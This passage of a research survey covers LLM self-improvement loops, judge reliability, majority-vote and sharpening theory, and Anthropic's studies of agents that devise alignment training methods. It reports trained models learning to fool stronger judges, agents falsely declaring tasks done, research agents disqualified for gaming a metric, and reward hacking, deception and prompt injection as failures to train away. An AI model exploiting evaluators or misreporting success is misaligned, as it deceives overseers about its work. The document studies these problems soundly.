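Zhou proposes making the judge commit to its own answer before it compares anything. When the judge was only told to solve the problem and reject doubtful answers, it accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When it first had to write "My answer" and a result, it accepted about 1%, even though it could see the answer it was judging. Hiding that answer until the judge had finished worked equally well.

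Zhou concludes that seeing an answer anchors the judge, and that committing to its own answer first prevents this. Extra computation may also explain the size of the improvement. In the experiment with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 and had its reasoning turned on. In the programming test, where both kinds of judge could write more than 12,000 tokens, committing first reduced the 8B judge's overstatement from 38 points to 23, which is useful but far from the near-perfect result on word problems. It made the 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong.

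When the solve-first judge provided the training signal, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the false improvement, but the model's accuracy stayed flat. The method also requires a final answer that a program can match, so it does not yet apply to the open-ended requests that researchers designed self-rewarding for.

### Outside judges in the training loop

Some studies have replaced the self-judge with a separate model to test whether a better judge produces a better model. In their study of self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B, Wang, Wang and colleagues ran the same four rounds with two sizes of AutoJ, a model trained to evaluate answers, as the judge.

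| Judge in training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before the loop | 5.96% | 8.73% | 6.3 | 4.81 |
| The model itself | 19.69% | 19.92% | 8.8 | 5.66 |
| AutoJ-6B | 22.36% | 20.95% | 10.0 | 5.45 |
| AutoJ-13B | 28.94% | 19.59% | 13.8 | 5.58 |

The researchers concluded from the raw win rate and Arena-Hard that training with the larger judge, AutoJ-13B, brought a significant improvement. On the length-controlled win rate, however, the model trained with AutoJ-13B did no better than the one trained on its own judgments, and on MT-Bench it did slightly worse. The obvious explanation is that AutoJ-13B taught the model to write longer answers, although the researchers do not report answer lengths.

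The conflict between metrics was sharper for the researchers' own variant of self-rewarding. With AutoJ-13B as the judge, the second round raised the raw win rate from 31.3% to 35.4% and the Arena-Hard score from 14.7 to 22.4, but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 26.6% to 19.9%. The resulting model had the best raw win rate and Arena-Hard score of the models the study trained from Llama-3.1-8B, even though the second round had undone a large part of the gain in length-controlled win rate.

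The meta-rewarding team tried Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times the size of the model in training, as the judge. After one round, the length-controlled win rate was 24.6%, slightly below the 25.5% before the loop, while meta-rewarding with the model's own judgments reached 27.9%. The team suspected that Starling favours long answers. One round is a short test, but it doesn't support the idea that a larger outside judge is automatically better. The team also compared its final model with one trained using SPPO, a similar method whose reward model had learned from human and GPT-4 data. The results were close, at 39.4% for meta-rewarding and 38.8% for SPPO.

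Training with judges that reason before giving a verdict seems to help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) evaluated the trained models with a separate, stronger judge. Models trained with reasoning judges scored higher than those trained with non-reasoning judges, but only when the reasoning judges had learned from the stronger judge's own reasoning and could reason at length. With enough training, however, even Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. A better training judge can therefore produce a model that exploits the evaluator too.

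### Copying a stronger model instead

When the judge is stronger than the model in training, a simpler alternative is to have the judge write the answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches. At the time, open models commonly learned first from GPT-3.5's answers and then from GPT-4's preferences. Researchers credited the second step with large gains, but GPT-4 was also a better model than GPT-3.5.

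The experiment used a fixed set of prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. One group of models first learned from GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then used DPO to learn from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. The other group only learned to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then judged both groups with the same judging prompt as in training, which should have favoured the group trained on its preferences.

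Feedback raised win rates by more than ten points over imitating GPT-3.5 for every starting model except Llama 7B. But imitating GPT-4 matched or beat feedback for every starting model, and the result was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. GPT-4's preferences added little or nothing when the first step already used GPT-4's answers.

The starting model mattered more than which model's answers GPT-4 compared. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% after learning from preferences between its own answers and GPT-3.5's, and 68.5% when Llama 7B's answers replaced its own. Llama 7B reached only 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral also gained more from feedback when trained with DPO (14.4 points) than with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method (at most 3.4 points). The researchers suspect that their limited computing budget reduced PPO's gains.

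Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simulation with 100 possible actions. If the student mostly produces mediocre actions, preference feedback can only move it towards the best of those. Copying a good teacher lets it reach actions it would almost never have tried. Feedback should therefore work better than copying only when the student already produces some answers better than the teacher's, or when no good teacher exists.

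Both sets of win rates are probably too high for the trained models, because the teacher or critic was also the evaluator and the rates were not corrected for length. If GPT-4 favours models that learned from its text, as *Preference Leakage* found in comparisons with Gemini, this may have raised the win rates for imitation more than those for feedback. An evaluation by people or by an unrelated judge would show whether the ranking holds.

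No one seems to have directly repeated this comparison on newer models. The results with reasoning judges fit its finding that the gain depends on the critic. Its explanation fits less well with the self-rewarding baseline in the meta-rewarding study, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained ten points over four rounds from its own judgments, so a strong critic can't have been making up for a weak teacher. That study did not test whether copying a stronger model's answers to the same prompts would have produced a larger gain.

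### Agreement with people, and judges held in reserve

The main argument for judges is that they usually agree with people and cost far less. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. *Preference Leakage* (Li and colleagues) cites a correlation of 0.967 between Arena-Hard's ranking of models and human votes on hard prompts.

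This is good evidence that judges can rank a varied set of models. Measuring the gain from a self-improvement loop is harder, because it means comparing two versions of the same model that may differ by only a few points. Training has also pushed the newer version toward answers that a judge scores highly. The judge's ratings of those answers may differ from people's ratings, even if the two agree on ordinary answers.

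Zhang and colleagues tried to address this with held-out judges, which score the final model but play no part in its training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GPT-5.4's scores, both to write better answers and to predict how GPT-5.4 would rate them. They report that the gains persisted when the held-out judges scored the model, so at least some gains from training on a judge's scores are not specific to that judge. They also repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Base.

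Their results also show how much the measured gain depends on what a single judge is asked to do. When GPT-5.4 compared the trained and untrained models' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts in pairs, it preferred the trained model's 59.2% of the time. When it scored each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the average rose from 0.788 to 0.792 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pairwise result suggests a substantial improvement, while the separate scores suggest almost none. Both can be true, since a small but consistent advantage wins many comparisons.

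Held-out judges can't catch errors that all judges tend to make. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 judges on 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers, which people had labelled as successes or failures. On 284 hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%. The judges shared a bias towards leniency. They often accepted runs in which the agent wrongly declared the task done, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. The human annotators had at first disagreed on most of the hard cases, so people find them difficult too.

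The most reliable judges in that test, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cost too much for the millions of verdicts that training requires. Sun and colleagues therefore trained two smaller judges to detect false claims of success. These came closest to the accuracy of the expensive models, for a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost.

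## What theory predicts about when a loop helps

A judge that makes many mistakes can still help a model improve, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. That difference depends on the model and the task, which is one reason the same recipe can help one model and harm another. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure this difference before training.

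### The generation-verification gap

Their measure, the generation-verification gap, is the accuracy of the answers a judge selects minus the accuracy of all the answers the model wrote. In a self-improvement loop, the judge is the model itself. Suppose a share $e$ of its answers to a question are right, and that as judge it accepts a share $f$ of the wrong answers and rejects a share $m$ of the right ones. If it keeps only what it accepts, the gap is

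$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}-e \;=\; \frac{e(1-e)(1-m-f)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}$$

If a model is right 40% of the time and accepts 80% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, 51.6% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 11.6 points. If it accepts 80% of both kinds, the gap is zero. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, the gap is negative and training on the accepted answers does harm. The factor $1-m-f$ is the signal strength $J$ from Gupta and Joshi's survey of faulty checkers. Because of the factor $e(1-e)$, there is nothing to gain on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

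Song and colleagues had 21 base models answer each GSM8K question 128 times and judge every answer once. In one version, the model reasoned about the answer and scored it from 1 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counted as acceptance. The table shows some of the results. The relative gap is the gap on each question divided by the room left for improvement, averaged over questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in points | Relative gap |
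|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6% | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 3.4 | 12.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 45.7% | 2.1 | 6.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 74.2% | 2.6 | 13.2% |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

Song and colleagues report that the relative gap grows steadily with the computation used for pre-training, although Qwen-1.5 7B falls below the 4B model. This trend fits the poor results of self-rewarding on Llama-2 compared with Llama-3, but those runs mostly scored answers by likelihood, a method this experiment did not test.

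Song and colleagues also conclude that small models can't improve themselves, but their figures only partly support this. Llama-2 7B, one of their examples, had a gap of 2.3 points when it scored each answer by the probability it gave to the word "Correct". With the same method and threshold, Qwen-1.5 14B had a gap of −2.0 points. How researchers ask for a judgment can therefore matter more than model size. Combining two kinds of judgment usually widened the gap, which may be why Zhou and colleagues' Mistral model improved most when it was trained on pairs where its two scores agreed.

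The gap also varies by task. On factual questions from Natural Questions, Qwen-2 72B was right 41% of the time, but its gap was only 0.3 points. Checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it, which fits the small effect of self-rewarding on knowledge tests. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is far easier than solving the puzzle, so the gap should be larger there. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2 72B had a gap of 17.0 points, starting from an accuracy of only 8.8%, but the 7B model had no gap, apparently because it couldn't carry out even this easy check.

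When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for the 7B and 72B models. Many of the re-runs levelled off after about as many rounds. The longer-lasting loops, such as R-Quest and J-Zero, all had some outside source of information.

The gap predicts the gain from training only if the trained model reproduces the selected answers and learns nothing else. In the experiment, the 7B and 14B models gained more than the gap in the first round because they also learned the required answer format. Self-rewarding fits this assumption even less, since on Llama-3.1-8B the gain came from DPO and not from imitating the best-graded answers. The gap is therefore better at showing whether a judge's scores are informative than at predicting how much a model will gain from them.

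### Three votes on a two-answer question

Majority voting replaces the judge with a count. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability $p$ on each independent try. The majority of three tries is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=3p^2-2p^3$$

If $p$ is 60%, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If $p$ is 40%, it is right 35.2% of the time. Now suppose that each round of training makes the model answer exactly as often in each way as its last majority vote did. Feeding the result back into the formula gives:

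| Round | Model that starts at 60% | Model that starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 97.2% | 2.8% |

The first model becomes almost always right and the second almost always wrong. Agreement among the votes rises at the same rate in both, so nobody could tell them apart without an answer key.

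More votes don't help the second model. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* shows this by separating two sources of error. Chance variation in which answer wins shrinks as the number of votes grows, but if the model's most common answer is wrong, more votes can't correct it. If $p$ is at least $\gamma$ away from one half, the majority of $m$ votes is the model's less common answer with probability at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. With 201 votes, the majority is right at least 98% of the time for the first model and wrong at least 98% of the time for the second.

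An accuracy of 60% on a whole test usually averages over a mixture of these cases. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on seven questions out of ten and about 13% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. Repeated voting raises the average to 70%, because the model ends up always right on the first seven questions and always wrong on the other three. Harder tests have more questions that the model usually gets wrong, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. This fits R-Zero's decline, in which the votes became less accurate as the questions became harder.

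*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO adds to the problem by giving the largest advantages to answers that win the vote most narrowly. It proposes rewarding an answer only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the runner-up. This guards against weak majorities, but a wrong answer with a strong majority would still be rewarded.

The two-answer example is too pessimistic for most maths problems, because wrong numerical answers often differ from one another and the right one can win with 30% of the votes. A more important flaw is that the example wrongly treats each question separately.

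### Wrong votes that cancel out

TTRL often turned wrong majority answers into right ones, which would be impossible if voting only strengthened the most common answer to each question. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes the corrections to training on other problems, since each update changes the same weights for a whole batch. The paper estimates that a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

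Wrong labels therefore do little harm if they push the weights in unrelated directions. A hundred such pushes add up to about ten times the size of one, compared with a hundred times if they all point the same way. Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority votes with the update from correct labels on five Qwen and Llama models before training. After correcting for sampling noise, they could not distinguish the two directions on any model. In Qwen3-4B-Base's first training batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority, but the update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

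The pattern of the errors mattered more than their number. When the researchers reversed about 30% of the correct rewards at random, the direction of the update did not change. When they reversed the same share according to the length of the answer, the update pointed slightly away from the correct update. A judge that overrates long answers makes this second kind of error, which helps explain why a self-grading model can drift towards longer answers even when most of its grades are reasonable.

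Errors should also fail to cancel out when a loop keeps returning to similar problems, because errors on near-copies of one exercise probably point in the same direction. By its fifth round, R-Zero drew more than half of its questions from three types. Wilson and colleagues did not test whether such repetition prevents cancellation.

Even with varied problems, the equivalence holds only for single updates. After 20 steps, training on votes raised the accuracy of majority answers on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct labels raised it to 84.5%. The small errors from each step also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. All the training runs were short and used Qwen3-4B-Base. Qwen models improve even with random rewards, so the comparison of updates, which included Llama, is the more general evidence.

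### Concentrating on answers the model already has

Votes, self-grades and confidence measures are computed from the model's own output, so they can't add information the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that loops work by making good answers easier to reach. They call this sharpening, because training concentrates probability on the answers the model scores highest.

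Their theorems use the simplest score, the log-probability of a whole answer under the starting model, $\log p_0(y)$. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model then leads to

$$p(y)\;\propto\;p_0(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Take a question with three possible answers, which the model gives 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If $\beta$ is one third, the exponent is 4, and the probabilities become 86.6%, 11.2% and 2.2%. Now take two such questions. The most common answer is right on one, and the least common is right on the other. Sharpening has opposite effects on the two measures of success:

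| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, first question | 50% | 87% |
| pass@1, second question | 20% | 2% |
| Average pass@1 | 35% | 44% |
| pass@10, first question | 99.9% | 100% |
| pass@10, second question | 89% | 20% |
| Average pass@10 | 95% | 60% |

The model answers better on a single try but has nearly lost the ability to solve the second question. The theory therefore predicts higher pass@1 and, where the model's most common answer is wrong, lower pass@k at large $k$. Song and colleagues saw both changes when Qwen-1.5 7B trained on answers it had accepted. With correct labels, pass@k did not fall, so selection errors caused the loss. In Wilson and colleagues' run with majority votes, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points, while the accuracy of 64-vote majorities rose by only 2.6. Absolute Zero's code results suggest the same pattern but are inconclusive.

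Sharpening also requires the model to produce its highest-scoring answer often enough to learn from it. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient $C$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the best answer. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs on the order of

$$\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

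samples, ignoring smaller logarithmic terms. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of prompts on which it may fail. Long answers make $C$ enormous. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Practical methods can succeed with far fewer samples because an answer need not match the best one word for word, and the theory has a looser version that allows for this. Training methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can also avoid the dependence on $C$ under further assumptions.

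In the accompanying experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 answers beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, for at least one model on every task. Training on the chosen answers raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% of its starting value on MATH, but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures are for the best checkpoints, on combinations of model and task that had looked promising beforehand.

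The assumption most likely to fail is that the model's most probable answer is also a good one. On GSM8K, choosing answers by probability made GPT-3.5 worse because it favoured short answers with too little reasoning. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) extends the sharpening account to other label-free rewards and likewise concludes that training helps when the model's initial confidence matches correctness and otherwise reinforces its errors. Sharpening alone doesn't explain how wrong majority answers become right on problems outside the training set. It also doesn't fully explain Absolute Zero, because running code adds information that was not in the model.

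### Stability without correctness

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend this analysis to repeated rounds in which the current model's log-probability is the reward. They ask how often the final model gives its own favourite answer, $y_T^*$, a probability of no more than $1-\delta$. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, that share of prompts is at most on the order of

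$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\right)$$

The number $\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model, which is large if that model spreads its probability over many answers. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's model gives to its most likely answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ measures the most likely answer's margin over the second most likely. The proof also assumes that the model can represent the ideal result of every update.

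Since the second term shrinks exponentially, Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. Under their definitions, however, going from one round to infinitely many can at most halve the bound. The minimum $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, and the second term can never be larger than the first. For the 100-token answer above, $1/c$ is about 38,000, so even ignoring $\gamma$ and $\delta$, $n$ would have to exceed that number before the bound ruled anything out. The two original self-rewarding rounds used about 4,000 and 7,000 pairs.

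More importantly, the theorem is about confidence, not correctness. The voting model that ended up wrong 97% of the time would count as a success because it settled firmly on one answer. Fu and colleagues support the theorem by citing the common pattern of early gains followed by a plateau, but the theorem is equally compatible with falling accuracy. It also doesn't cover the original self-rewarding method, which used a grading prompt. Grades from such a prompt can disagree with likelihood scores, as they did on Mistral-7B.

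*CREAM* contains a weaker stability result for self-rewarding with likelihood scores. Wang, He and colleagues prove that alternating between labelling pairs and training on them converges if each training step finds the best possible weights. Convergence doesn't imply improvement, and in their longer run Llama-3's accuracy fell well below its starting point. They attribute the drop to forced choices between answers of similar quality. When two answers are equally good, labelling one as better adds only noise, but DPO trains on the label as if it were certain. Their variant instead splits the weight between the two orderings.

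### When good and bad answers become alike

A loop can also stall because its training pairs no longer differ. Wang, Wang and colleagues, who ran the five-model test of self-rewarding, start from the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each pair changes the weights:

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log p(y_w)-\nabla\log p(y_l)\big)$$

The term $\hat r$ is the difference $s(y_w)-s(y_l)$ from the DPO loss, so the first bracket always lies between 0 and 1. The second bracket compares the weight changes that would make the winning and losing answers more likely. Their theorem limits its size:

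$$\big\|\nabla\log p(y_w)-\nabla\log p(y_l)\big\|\;\le\; K\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers. The theorem assumes that each answer comes from such a representation and that the gradient changes smoothly with it. If the two representations converge and $K$ stays bounded, the gradient vanishes, so learning stops.

The theorem doesn't show that the representations will converge, or that $K$ stays bounded, since $K$ may differ for every pair. The evidence for convergence is a measurement on Llama-3.1-8B, where the representations of winning and losing answers became more similar over the rounds. That measurement used the angle between representations, while the theorem concerns the distance between them. Most training software also rescales small gradients, so a shrinking gradient doesn't necessarily make the steps proportionally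 smaller.

The result fits the smaller gains that most of the five models made in later rounds. It fits Mistral-7B less well, because that model gained seven points in its third round. Llama-3.1-8B still gained 2.4 points in its fourth round, when the score gap in its training pairs had shrunk ninefold. A vanishing gradient should leave a model's accuracy roughly unchanged, so it can't explain why Llama-2's accuracy fell, or why Llama-3's had fallen by the fifth round. Training on wrong labels explains those drops more easily.

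### Data that still has something to teach

In loops that write their own problems, the same loss of signal can affect the whole dataset. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contains more structure that the model can learn. Their measure of this structure, called epiplexity, is roughly

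$$\sum_i\left(\log\frac{1}{P_i(z_i)}-\log\frac{1}{P_{\text{end}}(z_i)}\right)$$

$P_i$ is the model just before it trains on token $z_i$, and $P_{\text{end}}$ is the model after all the training. A token with a loss of 5 bits under $P_i$ and 2 bits under $P_{\text{end}}$ adds 3 bits to the total. A trivial token has almost no loss under either model, and a random one has a loss of 5 bits under both, so neither adds anything.

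The researchers applied the measure to Absolute Zero's three kinds of programming task. Tasks that required writing a program contained the most learnable structure, and stronger questioners produced more of it. Larger solvers extracted more, but only up to a point. During self-play, the amount of learnable structure fluctuated widely instead of rising. The researchers recommend improving the questioner and judge along with the solver, giving the model more capacity as it improves, and seeking out new material.

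R-Zero's repetitive questions and A-RSI's success with refreshed tasks both fit this account. But R-Quest held its gains for ten rounds with a model of fixed size and a small, fixed set of outside examples, so growing capacity and a continuing supply of new material are not always necessary. The measure is new and has had little testing. It also doesn't distinguish useful structure from harmful structure, since a model can learn a consistent set of wrong answers as easily as a consistent set of right ones. Liu, Qi and colleagues accept that researchers must track accuracy alongside it.

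## Transfer tests of alignment methods found by AI agents

AI agents can now invent training methods, write the code and run the experiments with little human help. When they work on alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend, they usually tune a method on a small model that trains quickly. The method is only useful if it also works on the much larger models that people rely on. As with self-improvement loops, a gain may not carry over to models and tasks other than the ones used to find it. Anthropic tested this twice in 2026. In April, a method found by agents made no clear difference to one of the company's production models. In August, methods found by newer agents carried over to other small models much better.

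### Performance gap recovered

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues, in earlier work on the problem, measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{weak}}}$$

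Here $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $a_{\text{student}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher's labels, and $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

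Human researchers had made slow progress. The research group EleutherAI tried several changes to the original training and found that only one, an extra loss term based on confidence, showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, the model used in most re-runs of R-Zero. The models had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data, and the agents shared findings and code.

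The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The starting directions helped the agents. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without them soon settled on similar ideas and scored lower, at almost three times the human score.

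The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test scores guided their search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set a validation set, and part of the 0.97 may come from fitting those particular questions. The researchers also disqualified some entries for gaming the metric. Tests on other tasks are therefore better evidence of what the agents had found.

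### From chat to maths, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks: judging whether maths solutions and computer programs were correct. They could adjust each method's settings but not its design. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate on code than on maths.

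These tests changed the task but kept both models. The test on Claude Sonnet 4 changed the model, the dataset and the training software together. It used a method that corrects the weak teacher's labels with Bayes' rule:

$$P(y\mid w,x)\;\propto\;P(w\mid y,x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a pair of answers, $y$ is the correct label, and $w$ is the teacher's label. The method takes $P(y\mid x)$ from the strong model's own preference between the answers. It estimates $P(w\mid y,x)$, the teacher's reliability, from signs such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its predictions then help correct the labels again.

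Suppose the teacher prefers answer B and is right about such pairs 60% of the time. If the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, the combined probability that A is better is 61%, which overturns the teacher's label. If the strong model gives A only a 52% chance, the combined probability is 42% and the label stands. The method can therefore correct very little when the strong model only slightly prefers one answer.

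Wen and colleagues say this happened on Anthropic's production data. Their best configuration improved Sonnet 4's held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they asked only for a one-letter choice between the answers. Letting the model reason first might have revealed stronger preferences, but they did not try it. They also suggest a more general explanation: the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets on which the agents found them. Both explanations could be right, and a single test that changed so much at once can't distinguish between them.

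The test also provides little evidence about the agents' top result. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the full report gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well below the top score of 0.97. The researchers do not report trying the top-scoring method on Sonnet 4.

### Ten failures with several benchmarks each

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, train small models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and every method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not use benchmark data or text from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code to enforce this.

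The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. This resembles PGR, but the ceiling is a perfect score instead of the score of a model trained on correct labels. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the geometric mean is 40%, while the ordinary average is 57%.

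The researchers then tried a leading method for each failure on a larger model. The table gives the agents' best scores, from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's account of the same study on Anthropic's site.

| Failure | Model used in the search | Gap closed | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | 96% | Qwen 4B | 2.0 |
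| Deception | Gemma 2B | 82% | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | 79% | Qwen 4B | 2.0 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | 67% | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | 60% | Phi 14B | 2.0 |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | 57% | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | 41% | Phi 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | 40% | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | 39% | Phi 14B | 2.0 |
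| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | 26% | Qwen 4B | 2.0 |

In this study, reward hacking means exploiting a flawed measure of success, prompt injection means obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output, and sycophancy means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Some of these benchmarks were more demanding than others. The prompt injection benchmark tested an agent using tools, whereas the search had used text tasks, while the power seeking benchmark only used new games from a benchmark in the search. The gains also held on the larger models, including four from a different developer than the model in the search, but none had more than about 14 billion parameters.

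The researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so the cleanest test was Petri, an automated audit that played no part in the choice. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every combination of failure type and conversation length, for both the small and the larger models.

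The audit gains varied much more than the benchmark gains. On prompt injection, the winning method lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to the safest score. On deception, the winning method had closed 82% of the benchmark gap but lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7, 28% of the way to the safest score. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard scored 5.4, so the agents' later progress on the benchmarks brought no measurable improvement in the audit.

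The training also very probably made models worse at following instructions, which is easy to miss in the paper's phrase "largely preserving general capability". Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly lowered scores on tests of knowledge, maths or following instructions. With 200 or 300 questions per test, however, a method failed this check only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but it very probably doesn't explain why scores fell with all ten methods.

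### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers who had at least one year of experience in AI safety, and 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea to design a training method, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

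The people had to submit their ideas without running any experiments. This was a severe handicap because an idea that helped on four benchmarks but did nothing on a fifth scored zero, and its author could not fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents, by contrast, tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, chance alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard errors above that method's true level. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

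Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the human figure averages all six of the researchers' ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea.

A separate experiment tested whether the agents needed human ideas to start from. Thirty runs that began with one of the human ideas did about as well as 30 that did not. The agents in all 60 runs could read the same published research, so the result doesn't show that agents could do without human work altogether.

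### Why the August methods carried over better

An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports one part of the explanation. They let agents search for a defence against prompt injection using only one benchmark, and the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On the two other benchmarks from the full set, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 11.9%.

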